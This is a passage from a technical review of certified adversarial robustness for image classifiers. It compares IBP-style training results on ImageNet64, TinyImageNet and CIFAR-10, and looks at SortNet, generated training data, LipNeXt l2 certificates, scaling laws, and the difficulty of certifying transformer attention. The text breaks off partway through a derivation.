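At 8/255, the images may not be what limits certified accuracy, because a different architecture does better than ReLU networks on the same images. For this reason, De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at this radius, which would explain the plateau near 36%. An ordinarily trained CNN-7 misclassifies 8.73% of unmodified images, so this architecture can't reach 100% certified accuracy as it is now trained. No one has shown how far below 100% the images would keep a better architecture.

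## What does the record on ImageNet show?

Vision networks usually process ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Research on certified training against l-infinity perturbations instead uses ImageNet64 and TinyImageNet, whose images have less than a tenth as many pixels. The perturbation radius is almost always 1/255.

This family of methods seems to have produced no deterministic l-infinity result on full-resolution ImageNet. Neither De Palma nor Melis and colleagues list one among the published results they compare, although an isolated result may exist elsewhere. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) scaled deterministic certificates to ImageNet, but for l2 distance.

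Working with small images does not in itself weaken the guarantee. Suppose a classifier first shrinks a large photograph by averaging blocks of pixels. If no channel of the original changes by more than 1/255, no average does either, so a proof for the small image also covers the large one. However, shrinking removes detail, which lowers accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained an ordinary network on ImageNet64 and reached a standard accuracy of 51.16%. The best network they cite for full-size images reached 83.9%, though it was also much larger.

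### ImageNet64: more than double, from a low base

The table gives the main results for ReLU networks at 1/255. De Palma and colleagues trained the SABR and Exp-IBP networks for their 2023 paper on expressive losses.

| Year | Method | Network | Standard | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | WideResNet | 15.96% | 6.13% | Gowal and colleagues |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | WideResNet | 16.23% | 8.73% | Xu and colleagues |
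| 2023 | SABR | CNN-7 | 20.33% | 12.39% | De Palma and colleagues |
| 2023 | Exp-IBP | CNN-7 | 22.73% | 13.30% | De Palma and colleagues |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, retuned | CNN-7 | 25.94% | 13.69% | De Palma |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | CNN-7 | 28.17% | 13.96% | De Palma |

CC-Dist's result in the last row was consistent across six runs, which averaged 28.62% standard accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.94 and ±0.19 points.

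Certified accuracy rose by 7.83 points, or a factor of 2.3, from IBP to CC-Dist. Some of this gain may come from better verification. Gowal and colleagues certified their network with interval bounds alone because a complete verifier was too slow, and the network still classified 9.12% of images correctly under their attack. A perfect verifier could therefore have added up to three points to the 2018 result without any change in training.

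The gap to the ordinary network of Gowal and colleagues has shrunk from 45.0 to 37.2 points, so eight years of work have closed about a sixth of it. Certified accuracy started so low that more than doubling it still left a large gap. If the first network had certified 50% of images, the same 7.83 points would have been a relative gain of only 16%.

A second doubling, to 27.92%, would still leave a gap of 23 points and would be much harder than the first. Without a more accurate network than CC-Dist, the verifier would have to certify 99% of the images that CC-Dist classifies correctly, up from half now.

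The size of the gap also depends on the reference network. The 51.16% comes from a WideResNet, a wide network with shortcut connections between layers, not CNN-7. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 reached 40.30% standard accuracy on ImageNet64. At this radius, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 2.7 points for the WideResNet and by about one point for CNN-7 on TinyImageNet. An ordinarily trained CNN-7 would therefore probably reach 41% to 43% on ImageNet64, making the gap 27 to 29 points.

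### TinyImageNet: larger gains and a disputed record

TinyImageNet has a longer list of results, all at 1/255. An ordinarily trained CNN-7 reaches a standard accuracy of 47.96% on it.

| Date | Method | Standard | Certified | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 27.82% | 15.86% | Xu and colleagues | original |
| 2021 | IBP with repairs | 25.92% | 17.87% | Shi and colleagues | original |
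| 2022 | SABR | 28.85% | 20.46% | Müller and colleagues | original |
| 2023 | STAPS | 28.98% | 22.16% | Mao, Müller and colleagues | original |
| 2023 | Exp-IBP | 38.71% | 26.18% | De Palma and colleagues | original |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | Mao and colleagues | retuned |
| February 2026 | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% | De Palma | original |
| June 2026 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues | original |
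| 2026 | SABR | 40.61% | 28.86% | Kaulen and colleagues | retuned |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues | retuned |

Between the 2020 result and AD-CERT, certified accuracy rose by 12.33 points, to 1.8 times its earlier value, and the gap to the ordinary CNN-7 fell from 32.1 to 19.8 points. If the retuned MTL-IBP network is the end point instead, the gain is 14.81 points and the gap is 17.3 points.

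There is no good evidence yet that AD-CERT beats older methods on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues describe its 28.19% as the best certified accuracy on this dataset, but their comparison uses the SABR network from CTBENCH, which has a certified accuracy of 20.96%. Kaulen and colleagues tuned a network trained with SABR, a method from 2022, and it is better than AD-CERT on both standard and certified accuracy. They tuned on the test images, which inflates their results somewhat, and AD-CERT might also improve if it were tuned as thoroughly.

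There is stronger evidence that CC-Dist is an advance. Its standard accuracy of 43.78% is higher than that of any retuned network Kaulen and colleagues list. The closest, a SABR network, has a standard accuracy of 42.10% and a slightly lower certified accuracy than CC-Dist.

Newer losses account for most of the gain on ImageNet. Between 2021 and 2026, the best certified accuracy from any method rose from about 18% to 30.67%, while retuning raised IBP's certified accuracy from 17.87% to 21.60%. Retuning IBP therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the total gain, compared with about 40% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 85% at 8/255.

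### What more classes do to certified training

De Palma trained CC-Dist on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, which use the same image size and radius, so comparing the results gives a rough measure of the effect of class count. Between TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, and ImageNet64, with 1,000, standard accuracy falls from 43.78% to 28.17% and certified accuracy halves, from 27.88% to 13.96%. Both fall even though ImageNet64 has almost 1.3 million training images and TinyImageNet only 100,000.

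Some of the fall is unrelated to certification, because choosing among 1,000 classes is harder for any classifier. But adversarially trained networks lose much less accuracy. The standard accuracy of De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 falls only from 47.18% on TinyImageNet to 40.30% on ImageNet64. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist is 3.4 points less accurate than its adversarially trained teacher, and on ImageNet64 the gap grows to 12.1 points.

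One likely reason is that CNN-7 is too small. Interval training uses part of a network's capacity, and separating 1,000 classes needs more of it than separating 200. De Palma had to widen the last hidden layer from 512 to 1,024 neurons on ImageNet64 to give the network more features than classes. Even without interval bounds, the adversarially trained CNN-7 is eight points less accurate than the adversarially trained WideResNet of Gowal and colleagues, which reached 48.48%. The two networks had different training schedules, so size may not explain the whole difference.

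Early results from Xu and colleagues seem to support this explanation. They trained four architectures on two datasets using CROWN-IBP with loss fusion.

| Architecture | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Certified, TinyImageNet at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 33.38% | 12.69% |
| DenseNet | 32.43% | 14.56% |
| WideResNet | 32.23% | 15.86% |
| ResNeXt | 31.75% | 13.05% |

CNN-7 was the best of the four on CIFAR-10 and the worst on TinyImageNet, though the two benchmarks differ in radius as well as in number of classes. When Mao and colleagues later retuned the same method for CNN-7, it certified 22.14% of TinyImageNet images, well above the WideResNet's 15.86%. CNN-7's earlier result on TinyImageNet was evidently due more to poor training than to its architecture.

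Mao and colleagues also found that networks trained with published settings often overfit, meaning that they did much better on training images than on new ones. A network too small to fit its training data would not overfit. Overfitting is more plausible on TinyImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, than on ImageNet64, which has about 1,280. De Palma's settings fit this pattern, since they penalize large weights five times as strongly on TinyImageNet as on ImageNet64. CNN-7 may therefore be large enough for TinyImageNet's 200 classes but too small for ImageNet64's 1,000. Measuring certified accuracy on the ImageNet64 training images would help to settle whether it is too small.

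### Is progress really steadier than on CIFAR-10?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed since 2021, while each entry in the ImageNet64 table is higher than the one before. The next table compares the average yearly gains in the best certified accuracy, in percentage points. The 2026 values come from CC-Dist for ImageNet64 and AD-CERT for the other three.

| Period | ImageNet64, 1/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
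|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 1.30 | – | 5.24 | 0.67 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 1.52 | 3.44 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 2023 to 2026 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Progress slowed on all four benchmarks after 2023. On ImageNet64, the recent gain of 0.22 points a year is not much larger than the 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The relative gains over three years differ more, at 5% and 1%, mainly because the ImageNet64 scores are so low. The slowdown on TinyImageNet is less certain, because the recent rate would be 1.50 points a year if the retuned MTL-IBP network were used as the end point.

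Standard accuracy on ImageNet64 has kept rising and is up more than five points since 2023. As on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, few of the newly correct images are certified. The verifier certified 59% of the images that Exp-IBP classified correctly, but only 50% of those that CC-Dist classified correctly.

The remaining difference between the benchmarks probably comes mostly from the radius. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy was higher than IBP's by 9.1 points on TinyImageNet and by 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two methods were within half a point of each other. The reduced ImageNet benchmarks therefore resemble CIFAR-10 at 2/255 much more than at 8/255.

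ImageNet64 at a radius of 1/255 is also closer in geometry to CIFAR-10 at 2/255 than to CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A 64 by 64 image has four times as many coordinates as a 32 by 32 image, so halving the radius from 2/255 to 1/255 keeps the straight-line distance from the centre of the ball to a corner at about 0.43. Nobody has shown that this distance determines how hard certification is. Still, the absence of a plateau at 1/255 is not evidence that certified training works better on larger or more varied images. Results on ImageNet64 at a larger radius might well plateau as they do on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

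Recent progress also looks faster than it was because methods were under-tuned earlier. Kaulen and colleagues improved MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet without changing the basic loss, mainly by reducing the weight on the interval loss and using different radii for training and for the attack. Researchers could have used the same settings in 2023, so some of the gain since then comes from better tuning.

On ImageNet64, certified accuracy rose by 0.82 points from Exp-IBP in 2023 to CC-Dist in 2026, according to De Palma's averages over six runs. The gain splits roughly into 0.26 points from retuning CC-IBP, which uses no teacher, and 0.56 from adding the teacher. Standard accuracy gained more from retuning (3.7 points) than from the teacher (2.2 points). The retuned networks also have the wider hidden layer, which may explain part of the gain attributed to retuning.

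The ImageNet64 series is also too sparse to establish a steady trend. Its six results come from four papers, published in 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2026, so a plateau of two or three years could easily go unnoticed. The last two papers have the same first author, De Palma. Similar code and the same architecture make the recent comparisons fairer, but no other group has reproduced them.

Few groups report on ImageNet64, partly because verifying one network takes about 12 days, according to De Palma. Mao and colleagues, Kaulen and colleagues, and Melis and colleagues all stopped at TinyImageNet. As a result, no one has run the kind of search on ImageNet64 that raised MTL-IBP's TinyImageNet result almost three points above the one in CTBENCH. Such a search could raise the ImageNet64 record by more than all the new methods since 2023 have.

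## Do other architectures, more data or larger models change the trend?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ReLU networks have stayed near 36% certified accuracy since 2021. Most were CNN-7 networks trained on the 50,000 original training images. A different kind of network passed 40% in 2022, so the plateau is not a limit of certification itself. But progress with these newer networks has since slowed too, and they do worse than ReLU networks at smaller radii.

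### Units that cannot amplify a change

A linear unit adds up its weighted inputs, so small changes in thousands of inputs can combine into a large change in the output. In 2021, Bohang Zhang and colleagues avoided this by replacing the linear unit with an l-infinity-distance unit. It stores one value w_i for each input x_i and computes

y = b + max over i of |x_i − w_i|

The output is the l-infinity distance between the input and a stored point, plus a constant b. This distance is the largest difference between an input value and its stored value. For example, take stored values of 0.2 and 0.7, inputs of 0.5 and 0.6, and b = 0. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the output is 0.3. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.2 and 0.4.

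If every input moves by at most ε, every difference moves by at most ε, and so does the largest one. A function whose output never moves further than its input is called 1-Lipschitz. Every unit in the layer has this property, so each of the layer's outputs also moves by at most ε, and the same argument applies to the next layer. No class score can therefore move by more than ε, however deep the network is.

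This means the margin can certify a prediction. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by ε while another class's score rises by ε, so the prediction holds as long as the margin exceeds 2ε, which makes the certified radius half the margin. At ε = 8/255, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network.

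A ReLU network can also be 1-Lipschitz in l-infinity distance if the absolute weights of every unit add up to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that this restriction severely limits the certified radius. Consider a task with d inputs, each 0 or 1, where the answer is "yes" if at least one input is 1. A unit that takes the maximum outputs 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", which allows a certified radius of 1/2. A linear unit must divide a total weight of 1 among all d inputs, so at least one input gets a weight of 1/d or less and has little effect on the output. The theorem limits every ReLU network restricted in this way, whatever its size, to a certified radius of 1/(2d) on some dataset for this task. With 3,072 inputs, that is about 1/24 of one brightness step.

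The theorem does not cover CNN-7, because CNN-7's weights are not limited in this way and its verifier bounds the network as a whole. The theorem therefore does not confirm De Palma's suspicion that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at 8/255.

### SortNet

SortNet, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses all the differences instead of only the largest. Each unit adds a stored constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. If each number changes by at most ε, the k-th largest also changes by at most ε, and the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the unit is still 1-Lipschitz.

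Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow, so the practical version gives the k-th largest value the weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), where ρ is fixed and 0 ≤ ρ < 1. During training, the unit drops each value at random with probability ρ and outputs the largest one left, which requires no sorting. The k-th largest value is the output only if it is kept and all the larger ones are dropped, and the probability of this is its weight. With ρ = 0.5 and values of 4, 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the average output is 2.625. With ρ = 0, only the largest value counts and the unit is an l-infinity-distance unit again.

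The table compares SortNet's best certified accuracy on each benchmark with the best results from training methods for ReLU networks.

| Benchmark | SortNet: standard | SortNet: certified | Best ReLU network, 2022 | Best ReLU network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 35.13% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 62.84% | 65.08% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 20.46% | 30.67% |
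| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79% | 9.54% | 8.73% | 13.96% |

At 8/255, SortNet leads AD-CERT by 4.55 points, more than ReLU networks have gained at this radius since 2018. Its standard accuracy is also about a point higher. SortNet also led briefly on ImageNet64, until ReLU networks overtook it in 2023.

The type of unit does not explain the whole lead. The first l-infinity-distance networks certified only 33.30% at 8/255, less than an IBP-trained ReLU network from the same year. A better training strategy raised the same architecture's certified accuracy to 40.06% in 2022, and SortNet added only 0.33 points. SortNet is also much larger than CNN-7. Its CIFAR-10 version has six fully connected layers with 5,120 units in each hidden layer, or about 120 million parameters, compared with about 17 million for CNN-7.

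SortNet's weakness at 2/255 probably comes from how it is verified. The best ReLU networks at this radius have loose interval bounds and rely on branch and bound for almost all of their certificates. SortNet relies on its simple bound alone, as IBP-trained networks largely do, and its 56.94% is close to the 55.99% of retuned IBP. A stronger verifier could add at most 0.89 points, because certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under a PGD attack, which is 57.83% for SortNet. The lack of convolutions may matter too, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest designing convolutional versions that suit images better.

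A larger SortNet, which took three to four times as long to train per epoch, raised certified accuracy from 17.92% to 18.18% on TinyImageNet and from 9.02% to 9.54% on ImageNet64. These gains are small, although neither network had extra training data.

### Training on generated images

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can supply almost unlimited training data. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such images improve certified accuracy. Its diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it introduced no outside photographs.

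Each epoch still had 50,000 images, but 70% of them came from a pool of 50,000 to ten million generated images. A larger pool therefore added variety without adding computation per epoch. The study covered two l-infinity methods at 8/255 and two l2 methods, LOT and GloRo, at an l2 radius of 36/255. An earlier version of the study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), gives the full results for the three largest pools. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

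| Network | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity-distance network | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |
| SortNet, ρ = 0.85 | 39.72% | 41.23% | 40.35% | 41.32% |
| SortNet, ρ = 0 | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |
| LOT, large (l2) | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloRo, large (l2) | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |

Every method gained between 1.6 and 5.3 points, nearly all of it from the first million images. Going from one million to ten million added at most about 0.1 points.

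The largest gain, 5.28 points, overstates how much the generated images helped the best network. It came from SortNet with ρ = 0, which was weak without them. Compared with the study's best SortNet without generated images, the gain is 2.06 points, and compared with the published 40.39% it is 1.39 points. Altstidl and colleagues could run each setting only once, and they warn that a different random seed or another small adjustment can change certified accuracy by half a point to a point. The l-infinity-distance network also started about six points below its published 40.06%, and its gain did not bring it back to that level.

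Comparing the two SortNet versions suggests that generated images help by reducing overfitting. Dropping values at random also reduces overfitting. Over a shorter training run, training and test accuracy differed by 4.16 points with dropping (ρ = 0.85) and 12.89 points without it (ρ = 0). With enough generated images, overfitting was no longer a problem, and the network did better without dropping. Across all the methods, larger reductions in overfitting went with larger gains in certified accuracy. This also explains the levelling off, since more images cannot help once the gap between training and test accuracy has closed.

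Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, propose another explanation from their work on l2 certificates. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so when the training set includes many of them, training can focus on a robust boundary instead of on hard cases. They found that training on generated images alone caused overfitting and lowered performance, while Altstidl and colleagues found that generated images alone worked better than real images alone. The two findings are compatible if a mixture works best.

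*Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, cites a measurement by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, growing from 50,000 images to a million would add more than 20 points, about four times the largest gain in the table. Either the rule fails for large training sets, or generated images improve certified accuracy much less than new photographs do.

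The only evidence on IBP-type training is discouraging. In initial experiments with the method of De Palma and colleagues, Altstidl and colleagues found that generated images made performance much worse. This does not rule out a gain, because the best interval weight may change with the data, and the main study did not pursue the question.

On CIFAR-100, generated images raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 9.20% to 17.28% for SortNet, but only from 9.36% to 10.47% for the l-infinity-distance network. The CIFAR-10 record of 41.78% dates from 2023 and still seems to be the highest deterministic result at 8/255. Other architectures and more data have therefore raised the plateau by about six points but have not ended it.

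### Billion-parameter networks with l2 certificates

Altstidl and colleagues did not enlarge the l-infinity networks because the computation grows with the square of the width. The best evidence on size therefore comes from l2 certificates, which cover a different set of perturbations. An l2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, an l2 ball of radius 1 contains an l-infinity ball of radius only 0.66/255. For an l2 radius of 36/255, the l-infinity radius is 0.09/255.

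For a long time, l2 networks did not benefit from depth either. Modern vision networks use residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output, x + g(x). If g can stretch distances by up to a factor of K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, so twelve blocks with K = 1 have a bound of 4,096. This is too pessimistic, because x and g(x) rarely change in the same direction. LiResNet, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes g a single convolution without a nonlinearity. The whole block is then linear, so its stretching factor can be estimated directly.

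On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, doubling the depth of a plain convolutional network from 6 to 12 blocks lowered its certified accuracy from 64.0% to 59.2%, and training failed at 18 blocks. LiResNet improved slightly with depth, from 65.5% to 66.3% and then 66.6% at the same three depths. On full-size ImageNet it reached 35.0% certified accuracy, and certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

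*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one and two billion parameters. It uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve l2 distances exactly. It also shifts some channels by one position, so that information passes between neighbouring parts of the image, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Earlier methods recalculated orthogonal matrices from unrestricted weights at every step, whereas LipNeXt updates the matrices directly, along directions that keep them orthogonal, and corrects the small accumulated errors once per epoch. This takes so little computation that the one-billion-parameter network trains faster per epoch than BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters.

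The table gives results on full-size ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Standard, trained for 36/255 | Certified, l2 36/255 | Certified, l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 21.1% |
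| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's. At 36/255, it is only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images, although LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points, almost as much as LipNeXt's new design and much larger size together improved on BRONet without those images.

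Hu, Hu and Fredrikson separated the effects of width and depth using a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, again at an l2 radius of 1. Each row of the next table has about twice as many parameters as the one above.

| Parameters | 32 layers, growing width | Certified | Width 2,048, growing depth | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | width 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 layers | 22.4% |
| 128 million | width 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 layers | 24.7% |
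| 256 million | width 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 layers | 26.2% |
| 512 million | width 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 layers | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | width 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 layers | 26.8% |

Each doubling in width added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Standard accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% over the same range. Extra depth stopped helping beyond 64 layers, but that result is uncertain. The network with 128 layers and width 2,048 was also included in a separate comparison of five shapes with a billion parameters each, where its certified accuracy was 28.9%. This differs from its first result by 2.1 points, more than any doubling in width added, and the paper does not explain why. The five shapes ranged from 28.6% to 30.0%, so shape mattered much less than total size.

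On CIFAR-10, larger networks needed more data to keep improving.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Generated images | Standard | Certified, l2 36/255 | Certified, l2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, quadrupling the network's size lowered certified accuracy at the larger radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute such losses to overfitting. Training the enlarged network with generated images raised its certified accuracy by 11.6 points, and doubling its size again added another 0.9 points.

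The last column can also be roughly compared with l-infinity results, because for a CIFAR-10 image an l2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the l-infinity ball of radius 1.95/255. The largest LipNeXt therefore certifies 55.8% of images at almost the usual radius of 2/255. This is about as many as retuned IBP, but LipNeXt's standard accuracy is 92.7%, compared with 67.49% for IBP. AD-CERT certifies about nine points more than LipNeXt at 2/255, but its standard accuracy is 13.5 points lower. For users who care most about standard accuracy, scaled-up l2 training may already be the better choice at this radius. It offers nothing comparable at 8/255, where the l2 certificate would need about four times the radius.

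Numerical errors make some of these l2 certificates less secure in practice than in theory. LiResNet estimates stretching factors with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues point out that its guarantee then depends on the precision of the whole computation. They also describe a demonstration against the reference code for GloRo, the method LiResNet builds on. The code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

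### How far adversarial training has scaled

Adversarial training has grown far more than certified training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, all at 8/255. They then fitted the loss with a formula of the type used for language models:

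loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. With realistic images, the most efficient use of extra computation was to increase network size and data at roughly the same rate.

Guided by this formula, they trained a network on 300 million different images and reached an attack-tested accuracy of 74%, three points above the previous record. Training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The formula predicts a plateau near 90%, and matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best result, so progress on this measure has also stalled.

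In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images is about 90%, little better than the predicted plateau. Roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels, so an attack-tested accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is not a sensible target. The 74% result also adds to the doubts about Zhang and Sun's ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255, because it exceeds that figure at four times the radius.

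IBP research has meanwhile kept to CNN-7 and mostly to the original 50,000 training images. The best adversarially trained CNN-7 described earlier has an attack-tested accuracy of 42.55% at 8/255, more than 31 points below the record. The record network's better architecture and training method explain some of that gap, but its larger size and additional training data probably explain much of it. CNN-7's plateau is therefore weak evidence about what large certified networks could do, and it doesn't show that they would improve as much as adversarially trained networks have. Doubling CNN-7's width at 8/255 changed certified accuracy by less than a point, though without extra data.

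### Combinations that remain untested

For l-infinity certificates, changing the architecture has had the largest effect, adding 4.55 points at 8/255 but losing 8.14 at 2/255. Generated images added about two points to the best SortNet at 8/255. Larger networks have added less than a point, but researchers have tried only modest increases in size, and hardly ever with more data. The l2 results suggest that larger increases should be tested together with more data, because LipNeXt needed both on CIFAR-10.

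No published study seems to have trained a much larger SortNet on generated images, or a SortNet of any size on generated images at 2/255 or on the ImageNet variants. For ReLU networks, the obvious untried experiment is to train a network with hundreds of millions of parameters on millions of generated images, using a retuned mixture of attacks and interval bounds. Such a network could also learn from a teacher with 74% attack-tested accuracy, although a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student, as De Palma found with a larger teacher on TinyImageNet. Verification might be the main obstacle at small radii, where a complete verifier already takes days for CNN-7.

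LipNeXt's design does not transfer directly to l-infinity certificates, because an orthogonal matrix preserves l2 distance but can stretch l-infinity distance by up to the square root of its width, a factor of 64 for width 4,096. Transformers, the architecture behind most of today's largest models, are even harder to certify. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so no fixed factor limits how much a change in the input can grow. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions of attention, but according to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

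## Can the trend be extrapolated to frontier models?

The simplest projection assumes that certified accuracy keeps rising at its past rate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose from 34.97% in 2021 to 35.84% in 2026, or 0.174 points a year. At that rate, it would take about 320 years to gain the remaining 55.43 points and reach 91.27%, the standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained CNN-7. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by 2.24 points between SABR in October 2022 and AD-CERT in June 2026, or 0.61 points a year. It would take 43 years to gain the remaining 26.19 points and reach the same 91.27%.

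### How far the projections spread

A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no accuracy can do. A common remedy is to fit the line to the log-odds of the certified accuracy p, written as a fraction:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of certified accuracy are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, so equal steps in log-odds add fewer percentage points as accuracy nears 100%. A step of 0.1 adds about 2.5 points at 50% but only 0.9 at 90%. At 8/255, the log-odds rose from −0.620 to −0.582 in five years. At that rate, it would take 385 years to reach the target of 91.27%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.347.

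The table shows how many years after 2026 each line reaches 91.27%. Each line runs from the best result published by the end of its starting year to AD-CERT.

| Starting year | 2/255, straight line | 2/255, log-odds | 8/255, straight line | 8/255, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14 | 22 | 117 | 138 |
| 2021 | 29 | 44 | 319 | 385 |
| 2022 | 47 | 71 | 312 | 378 |
| 2023 | 60 | 91 | 416 | 504 |

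The estimates range from 14 to 91 years at 2/255 and from 117 to 504 years at 8/255. Counting time in whole calendar years, as the table does, rather than in months is enough to raise the estimate at 2/255 from 43 years to 47.

At 8/255, differences of less than a percentage point greatly change the extrapolation. If AD-CERT's figure came from the weakest of the four teachers that Melis and colleagues tried, 35.21% instead of 35.84%, the straight line from 2021 would take almost 1,170 years to reach the target. If the series includes other architectures, its highest point is the 41.78% that SortNet reached in 2023 with generated images. Nobody seems to have beaten that since, so the recent rate is zero and extrapolating from it would never reach the target.

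These numbers are not forecasts, because past gains came in uneven jumps from unrelated sources, such as COLT's attacks inside the network, longer verification and robust teachers, which give little reason to expect the rate to continue. Part of the slope also reflects how thoroughly researchers tuned their methods, since Kaulen and colleagues found that earlier researchers had under-tuned most of them. The target is also arbitrary, because it comes from one small network and because, at 8/255, about a tenth of attacked images no longer match their labels even to human viewers.

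A perfect forecast for CNN-7 would still apply only to a small image classifier. Extending it to frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, requires four more assumptions: that the architecture is similar enough, that bounds stay useful in much deeper networks, that training and verification remain computationally feasible, and that someone can specify a property worth certifying.

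### A larger network of a different kind

CNN-7 has about 17 million parameters. Developers of frontier models rarely publish their models' sizes, but *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) mentions a training run by Moonshot AI at the scale of a trillion parameters, roughly 60,000 times as many as CNN-7.

The architecture also differs. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its attention heads compute a query, a key and a value from each token. Each head multiplies a token's query by the keys of the tokens available to it, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Attention therefore multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas CNN-7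 multiplies them only by fixed weights.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that this product, not the softmax, makes attention hard to certify. If the query stays fixed while the other tokens vary, an algorithm can compute the exact worst case quickly. If the query varies too and every token ranges over a box, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens, and even approximating the answer is hard once the scores can move by a constant amount. When tokens can only be replaced from a finite list of allowed substitutions, Ataei gives an efficient exact method.

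The existing verifiers enclose each product between planes. Suppose a query number q and a key number k can each be anything from −1 to 1. Two planes lie above the product qk everywhere in that square:

q − k + 1 and k − q + 1

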